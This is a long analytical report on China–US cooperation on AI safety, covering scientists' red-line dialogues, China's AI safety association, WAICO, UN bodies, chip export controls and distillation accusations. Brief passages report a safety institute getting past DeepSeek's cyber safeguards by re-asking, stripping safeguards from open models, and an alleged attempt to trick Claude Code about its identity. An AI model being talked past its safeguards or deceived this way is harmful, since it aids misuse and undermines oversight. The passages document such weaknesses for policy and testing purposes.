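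Sun Chenghao focuses on the 2024 understanding between China and the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and experts in unofficial dialogues to discuss whether it could cover other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. Instead, he proposes that the two countries examine each step in deploying and using nuclear weapons, identify where AI creates a danger, and look for limits both can accept. He advises against rushing into military talks or technical cooperation, because neither side will reveal much about its nuclear forces.

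Qi Haotian explains that a promise of human control may not be enough, because AI is entering military systems at many points besides the decision to fire. A commander could personally approve a strike based on a mistaken AI threat assessment without breaking the promise. Qi also suggests a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long made this pledge and the United States has refused to, so Washington would make the larger concession.

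For non-military cooperation, Sun suggests a shared scheme for classifying AI risks, and pilot projects in areas such as disaster management and early warning of disease. The pilots would be easy to start because they involve few secrets. They would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, although the officials who ran them would get used to working together.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Chinese officials might therefore find it easier to discuss an AI system's abilities than a treaty on AGI.

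### From statements to policy

A statement's influence on policy can be traced if officials credit it, a later text cites it, or a participant carries its ideas into a new job or project. A policy's resemblance to a statement is weak evidence on its own, since people who never attended a dialogue may have had the same idea.

IDAIS participants have presented their proposals to Chinese officials. On the second day in Beijing, they met senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the officials as enthusiastic, though FAR.AI was an organiser. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement. When Geoffrey Hinton was in China for the 2025 meeting, he also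 met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the country's 24 top officials. According to Concordia AI, the official summaries do not specify which safety risks they discussed.

The organisers describe no comparable meetings with the US administration. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that two signatories, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark of MIT, spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. Their host, Senator Bernie Sanders, does not conduct talks with China.

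Zhang Ya-Qin makes the strongest claim about the influence of IDAIS statements. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he says many governments, including China's, have used them as references for policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he co-founded IDAIS and does not name a policy. Written references to the Beijing red lines are easier to find outside government. For example, the World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it proposed its own "behavioural red lines" for AI.

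A firmer link is that some of the people who sign these statements also do practical safety work, though they might have done it anyway. Lam Kwok-Yan, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice. In May 2026 Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists among the participants a Huawei employee and Pan Xudong of Fudan, who had signed in Shanghai. Lu Chaochao, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and the laboratory released its tests for red lines in the same week as the Shanghai meeting.

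Other examples are so far only coincidences in time:

- Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, two months before his company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- The Venice group asked for emergency preparedness in 2024. In July 2026 Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI.
- Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who has signed three IDAIS statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026. The governments agreed to resume talks in May, and Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, the threat that the London group had discussed in April. Concordia AI records both remarks without claiming that one led to the other.
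- Tsinghua CISS, Concordia AI and several Western institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July 2025. Xiao's proposal on incident communication followed in June 2026, and the governments agreed on an incident channel that September.

The last sequence most strongly suggests that the dialogues influenced policy, because experts discussed a specific measure and governments later adopted something similar. But hotlines between rivals are an old idea, and officials in either government could have proposed one without the workshop. A negotiator's account or an internal paper that cited the workshop would settle whether it had an influence. No published law or agreement is known to credit an IDAIS statement.

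### Four criticisms

One complaint is that the same few people attend. The first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed before. But the meetings do bring in new people, since 30 of the 58 signed only once, and the regulars can resume earlier discussions. Selection is a harder problem. Toby Ord of Oxford University told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, but organisers who invite people worried about extreme risks should expect them to agree. The statements are therefore weak evidence of how a sceptical Chinese researcher would respond.

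Few signatories come from AI companies, which would have to obey the red lines. Employees of Zhipu, ByteDance, the Chinese start-up StepFun and Anthropic have signed at least one of the four statements, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba has. Executives also attended private meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, where they may have spoken more freely, but attending did not publicly commit their companies to anything. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance addressed this gap in a podcast with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba about what companies' first-hand experience could add to unofficial talks.

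Chinese participants may also be repeating the official line. Two Shanghai signatories work for CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and Fu Ying spent her career as a diplomat. Yet Chinese signatories in Beijing endorsed international audits and a large fixed share of research spending for safety, neither of which their government has promised, so they can go beyond official policy on technical matters. The Beijing statement leaves out censorship, surveillance and conventional military AI, which both sides may have preferred to avoid, so it is little evidence of what Chinese scientists think about those subjects.

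Finally, the statements bind nobody. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that international coordination "can be informal", and that countries have a rational interest in an eventual agreement because each wants the others to follow rules. Informality also lets scientists propose things that officials could not yet defend. But no one has to answer for a request that goes unmet. The Oxford and Beijing signatories asked developers to put a third of their AI research budgets into safety, and no leading developer is known to have done so, including those whose employees signed.

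## China's AI safety association and its place in international bodies

A national AI safety institute has a more formal role than the scientists' dialogues, since it can test models, compare methods with institutes abroad and advise its government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China had no equivalent until February 2025, when a group of research institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris.

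The most detailed account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The same three people wrote the AI Frontiers article on the subject, and Elmgren and Guest wrote the IAPS survey of possible Chinese partners, so agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

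### Too many candidates

At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. After the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI in July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become that institute. Some set up new institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China. Zeng Yi was involved in at least three efforts. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations in September, and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. The name he used at the UN is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so planning for the association had probably begun by then.

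Foreign institutes had to guess which Chinese body to approach. In October 2024 IAPS recommended five and suggested what kind of work to discuss with each.

| Job | Recommended partner | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | The Fangsheng platform, which checks answers for gender bias, violence and "public order and morality" |
| Testing and technical research | Shanghai AI Laboratory | OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform |
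| Safety standards | TC260, a committee of the national standards body | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| International exchanges | Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua | A yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
| International exchanges | BAAI | Safety sessions at its conference and close ties to IDAIS |

An institute that wanted to discuss both tests and standards would have needed at least two partners, neither of which could speak for the other. A partner's interests could also change between documents. TC260's voluntary framework covered loss of human control, and an early draft of its technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons. When the committee began turning that standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft left out these long-term risks.

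The British institute approached Chinese organisations anyway, and Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But China had no institute that could join when ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out the gap that week. DigiChina concluded that the lack of an institute had helped keep China out of important technical discussions. The other governments' institutes also had no official Chinese partner to compare test results with when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and alarmed financial markets worldwide.

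### February or June 2025?

DigiChina described CnAISDA's website on 6 February 2025. The association held its first public event on 11 February in Paris, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). More than 150 people registered on site. Xue Lan, who leads I-AIIG, chaired the meeting and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

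MIRI gives June 2025 as CnAISDA's founding date. It probably took this from the publication date of the paper by Singer and colleagues, which it cites for the association's leadership. That paper came out on 16 June 2025 but puts the launch in February. I-AIIG confirmed in July 2026 that CnAISDA "was officially launched in February 2025". Nobody has published the date on which the government approved the plan.

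### Members and leaders

CnAISDA's eight founding institutions are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Beijing's municipal safety institute is not among them, although its director, Zeng, is one of CnAISDA's experts. Singer and colleagues argue that forming a coalition spared the government from having to choose one of several rival institutions. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations.

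CCID is the AI safety association's most surprising member because it has done little work on AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development. CCID also offers testing services to the military industry, which could make some Western governments reluctant to share technical material with the AI safety association.

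CnAISDA announced no director at its launch, and its website listed ten experts without describing their roles. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's, and Yao and Xue have led its main events. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became its public champion, although her name did not appear on the website when Singer and colleagues examined it. Other leading figures include Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. These people have better access to Chinese officials than most foreign scientists could get, but they all have other jobs.

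The association's usual English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The Chinese name also uses the word "network", which describes the organisation better than "association" does.

### How it differs from the British and American institutes

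The British institute is a government body that began with an annual budget of £50 million (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and AI Frontiers reported the same later that year.

CnAISDA's legal standing is also less clear. DigiChina found no firm sign that it was a government office, though some of its members belong to ministries and the state supervises all of them. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, has since publicly confirmed this. Foreign institutes can therefore assume that Beijing approves of CnAISDA talking to them, but not that CnAISDA can commit a ministry to anything.

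In practice, CnAISDA differs most from the British and American institutes in testing. Those institutes test companies' models themselves, for example to see whether a model could help with a cyberattack, while CnAISDA leaves this work to members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. When CnAISDA appeared in Paris, Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* said it was unlikely to take on a role like that of the American and British institutes in the short term.

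The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions. Neither the United States nor China has yet built mature institutions for an AI safety dialogue, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

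Foreign testers can do some of their work without a Chinese partner. In July 2026, Alex Colville wrote in *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that the British institute could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again. He does not suggest that the institute needed CnAISDA's help. Shanghai AI Laboratory, in turn, used the British institute's Inspect software for its own tests of frontier risks. A formal partner would matter more for testing unreleased models and for agreeing on what a worrying result means.

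### What CnAISDA has published and tested

CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation at its launch. It proposed that the United Nations be the central platform for consultation and that safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. It also called for a scientific consensus on red lines and more spending on safety research.

The English and Chinese texts of the initiative differ in ways that could matter to a negotiator. The English text calls on governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may endanger humanity. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Without a threshold, which has to be defined and measured, the decision to warn can be left to someone's judgement. The English text also names "manipulation of public opinion" as a misuse of AI, while the corresponding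 Chinese passage refers to making and spreading false information.

The initiative also says the international community should be able to stop the spread and use of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with China's open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fu Ying defended open models in an article about the launch, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that openness also helps people find problems. Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could have catastrophic results. Both can be right about a given model, because outsiders may find a flaw and still have no way to repair every copy.

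CnAISDA had its first large opportunity at home in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it held panels on topics including technical verification and the risks of AI agents. It also reissued the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, one of China's most important AI developers, had signed the first version but was missing from the second.

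At the same conference a year later, CnAISDA held a private workshop on testing and standards for more than 70 people. Participants included delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the talks. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards.

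These projects belong to member institutions. CnAISDA does not seem to have published any model tests under its own name, so its main output so far is meetings and documents. The meetings are still somewhat useful to a foreign institute that previously had to find five separate partners.

### The network China has not joined

China was not among the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in December 2025, and no later announcement of its admission is known. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego that month, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

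Nobody has publicly explained why China was left out at the start. DigiChina reports three theories that observers discussed in private: Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. China was still outside ten months after CnAISDA's launch, so the lack of an institute cannot be the whole explanation.

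The members do not seem to have published statements for or against admitting China, so their views can only be inferred from their other actions. All ten signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised an inclusive research network. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite fierce opposition because it considered Chinese participation critical. American policymakers have worried that technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research. BAAI's listing on the Entity List is another obstacle. It does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI, so a cautious American official might avoid any meeting that BAAI attends.

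The new name could make Chinese membership easier to defend, because comparing measurements sounds less political than making common safety policy. It could also make CnAISDA a less obvious candidate, because a testing network needs people who run tests, and CnAISDA would have to send them from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory. The network could avoid the dispute by inviting those two institutions to a single exercise on open-weight models, which would not require Chinese membership or access to anyone's secrets.

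Membership in the network may also be worth less than it was in 2024. The United States had promised $11 million for its work, but $3.8 million of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled.

### Chinese scientists in international reports

China has been more successful in international bodies where scientists take part as individuals. Three senior Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a Bengio-led review of research on AI risks. Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. Their involvement makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the report as the work of foreigners alone.

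The Singapore Consensus has a narrower purpose. Its first edition, in 2025, sorted technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Singapore belongs to the network of institutes and has worked with BAAI, so it can bring together researchers who would have trouble meeting in Washington. The Chinese participants in 2026 included an employee of Huawei, which is under severe American trade restrictions.

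Both projects produce a shared account of the evidence, which officials would need before they could agree on a limit. Agreement on research priorities doesn't oblige anyone to fund the research, though, and someone who helps write a scientific report does not speak for a government.

### China's Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has also tried to create new institutions. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, its foreign ministry issued a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported discussing an international AI body within the UN. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" and emphasized helping poorer countries develop and use AI. AI Frontiers contrasts it with the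 Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. If those figures are correct, at most one founder is from North America or Western Europe.

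The day after the signing, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been created. That may be premature, because Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty, and states usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it. Xinhua gives no date for the agreement to take effect. On this evidence, WAICO has founding members and a seat but has not yet shown that it can operate.

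Its powers are even less certain. The founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but the published summaries of the agreement mention no inspections, model tests or shared safety standards. China's other promises at the conference mostly concerned access to technology. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and promised 30 countries a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather.

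Three Chinese agencies published their own international plans during the conference. According to ASPI, the NDRC's plan covered helping other countries develop AI, the industry ministry's covered ethics, and the Cyberspace Administration's covered AI agents. Foreign governments therefore again face the problem of finding the right partner, this time among ministries. A government that wants rules for AI agents might reasonably approach CnAISDA, the Cyberspace Administration or WAICO, and get a different answer from each.

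### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The panel can assess research but cannot make rules. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States voted against. Many American allies also voted in favour, so countries' positions on UN bodies do not simply follow their alliances.

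China has also been active in the UN's work on spreading AI skills. A UN-supported network of centres for this work opened on 5 July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. According to Zong's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026), Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) helped to develop it as China's representative. The network's leading centres come from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) quotes no North American participant and describes the network's purpose as narrowing the global AI divide, which is a different task from preventing accidents with frontier models.

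### The dispute over venue

Chinese leaders want institutions that any country can join and that give poorer countries more access to AI. At the July 2026 conference, Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to AP's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, a reference to American technology restrictions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported part of this position in Shanghai, saying that every nation needs "a seat at the table". The network of safety institutes includes far fewer countries, and Kenya is its only African member.

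Access also serves Chinese interests. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese systems are more likely to buy Chinese products and adopt Chinese standards. In Malaysia, a Chinese provincial government and a well-connected local company run a cooperation centre that ASPI describes as a showroom for Chinese AI and a base for private lobbying. The training may still be useful to the countries that receive it, because a government with no AI specialists could hardly judge whether a foreign model was safe.

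The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In a May 2026 interview reported by Reuters, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would build American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a bid to set global norms without a global body. The centre represents China in the Geneva network and has an interest in norms being set through a global body, but Bessent's words support its interpretation fairly well. Washington has been willing to discuss AI risks directly with Beijing, so it objects more to giving many countries a say than to talking to China.

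Some observers expect two rival systems. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told AP that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and India. The two groups do different things, and a country could in principle belong to both. The division would endanger safety if WAICO and the network of institutes each adopted tests that the other refused to accept, because a developer could then choose the easier test and still claim that its model had passed an international standard. Mutual recognition, which CnAISDA's workshop discussed, would reduce this risk.

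At CnAISDA's launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control over frontier AI depends mainly on coordination among the few countries that build it, while problems such as deepfakes are largely a matter for each country's own laws. On this view, China and the United States could discuss frontier tests in a small group without waiting for nearly 200 governments, and the UN could help other countries benefit from AI.

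Open-weight models complicate that division. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A developer anywhere can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Brazil and Indonesia may not build frontier models, but someone could misuse one in either country, or a serious fault could first appear there. Both have joined WAICO but not the network that compares safety tests.

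These bodies may find it easiest to cooperate by exchanging information about faults. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, said that AI developers and operators in China should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also urged countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and respond to risks. If China makes domestic disclosure a legal requirement, its officials will have reports they could exchange with foreign institutes. They would still have to decide whether CnAISDA, the NDRC or another agency should send them.

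## Export controls, blacklists and limits on access to models

If CnAISDA and a Western institute agreed to test a model together, American law might still stop them from exchanging the code. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and restricts the supply of almost any technology to particular Chinese organisations. American companies also try to keep Chinese users off their models, and China has its own restrictions. Governments adopted most of these measures for military or commercial reasons, but the measures also determine which safety projects are possible.

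### Chips, and computing power rented abroad

The United States requires suppliers to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they send controlled chips to China, and BIS can refuse. The main controls date from October 2022. A year later BIS extended them to less capable chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

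These rules restricted where chips could be sent, but not who could use them over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent chips in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

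BIS released a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives a company from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers have to find out who owns the centre's customers, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf.

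The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. At 40% of their top speed, 760 chips would take about 13 months to do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips but still allows ample computing power for safety tests, most of which need only enough chips to run a finished model.

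The chip controls may do more harm indirectly, by worsening the shortage of computing power that Lin Junyang of Alibaba described. However, more chips would not guarantee more safety research.

Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Beijing had a strong incentive not to reimpose controls on rare earths, because that would wreck the trade truce. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

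New chip controls did not stop the two leaders from endorsing cooperation on safety, but they may make it harder for officials to carry out. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the government talks on AI, so Chinese officials are discussing safety with the head of a department that helped tighten the controls.

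### Why Zhipu and BAAI are on the Entity List

Unlike chip controls, which apply to particular products, the Entity List applies to particular recipients. Once BIS has listed an organisation, a supplier usually needs a licence to send it anything the export regulations cover, including ordinary computers and unpublished software. The Commerce Department generally refuses these licences, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

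The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu AI and nine related companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025, saying they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on 25 March. BIS accused BAAI and another Beijing company of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American products to support military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes" (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

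In both cases, BIS refuses licences by default. BAAI's entry is stricter in that it also covers some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A British or Singaporean institute could therefore need an American licence to lend BAAI a server.

Neither notice names a military customer or project, so outsiders cannot check the accusations. BAAI criticised the decision and asked BIS to reverse it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

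The United States has removed organisations from the Entity List when it wanted cooperation. The notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to make joint energy research easier. But India is an American partner, and a committee that includes the Defense Department would find it much harder to agree to remove BAAI.

Both listings affected organisations with unusually close ties to foreign safety work. Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul eight months before its listing, and three of BAAI's leaders had signed the Beijing red lines. MLex, a regulatory news service, expected the Zhipu listing to harm international cooperation (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). Signing a safety pledge doesn't show that a laboratory avoids military work, so the listings may be justified. But other Chinese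 companies can see that engagement on safety did not protect Zhipu or BAAI.

### What an American safety researcher can still do

Suppose that an American researcher wants to work with BAAI on a test for deception by AI models. The export regulations do not cover information or software that is freely available to the public. They have a similar exemption for basic research whose results the researchers intend to publish. What the researcher may do therefore depends on what they share:

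| | Generally allowed | Generally needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Published work | Citing BAAI's papers, or writing one with its staff about basic research | Giving BAAI unpublished technical know-how from a company |
| Code | Posting the test online for anyone to download | Sending BAAI a private copy, unless the basic research exemption applies |
| Model access | Downloading BAAI's open models and testing them | Giving BAAI a copy of an unpublished model |
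| Payment | Buying a service from BAAI or paying a conference fee | Paying for an export to BAAI that itself needs a licence |

The same rules apply to Zhipu. They are less clear on whether either organisation may query an American model over the internet. The Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, but a model's answers could include controlled technical information. The American company's terms of use may exclude Chinese users anyway.

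The exemptions are least useful for the most sensitive safety research. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer could train a model to pass a test that anyone can read. Researchers therefore keep such tests private, which means they may need a licence to send them to BAAI or Zhipu.

The list of restricted partners can also change with trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A researcher planning a two-year project with a Chinese company cannot be sure that the project will remain legal throughout.

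### The NeurIPS dispute and Chinese limits on contact

In March 2026, a mistake about sanctions disrupted exchanges that American law allowed. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, cannot review or publish work from organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, because American law counts reviewing and publishing as services, according to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*. This list is much stricter than the Entity List, since it bars Americans from almost all dealings with those on it. But the conference handbook of 23 March linked to a Treasury search tool that also covers other lists, according to The Transmitter (2026). The tool's results include dozens of Chinese organisations, including large telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

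Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main scientific association, had accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. NeurIPS apologised after four days and said it had meant only the narrower list, which it described as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

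The apology did not end the dispute. The association and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding from Chinese scientists who wanted to attend, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Some Chinese scientists also refused to help oversee peer review. NeurIPS had corrected the legal error behind the dispute within a week, but these measures were still keeping researchers apart in April.

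In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Chinese law also requires a government security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad. Since 2024 the law has exempted data that come from academic cooperation, provided they contain no important data or personal information.

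This exemption has much the same weakness as the American ones. Two universities can exchange scores from a routine test, but the records of a serious AI incident might include users' conversations or details of a flaw in a power grid. A Chinese company might therefore need official approval before giving a foreign institute the information most useful for preventing a repeat.

### The distillation accusations of September 2026

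To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains another model to respond the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it to American models without permission.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of industrial-scale distillation of American companies' AI models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that they had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allegedly got around the American companies'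 ban on users in China by going through resellers called "transfer stations" and spreading their requests across many accounts. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The advisory identifies models, periods and methods, which American companies can compare with their own records. But its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know what happened, and some details are questionable. The advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also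 includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

These mistakes weaken the case against DeepSeek more than the general accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported large-scale distillation by Chinese companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both can see suspicious traffic, though they also compete with the companies they accuse.

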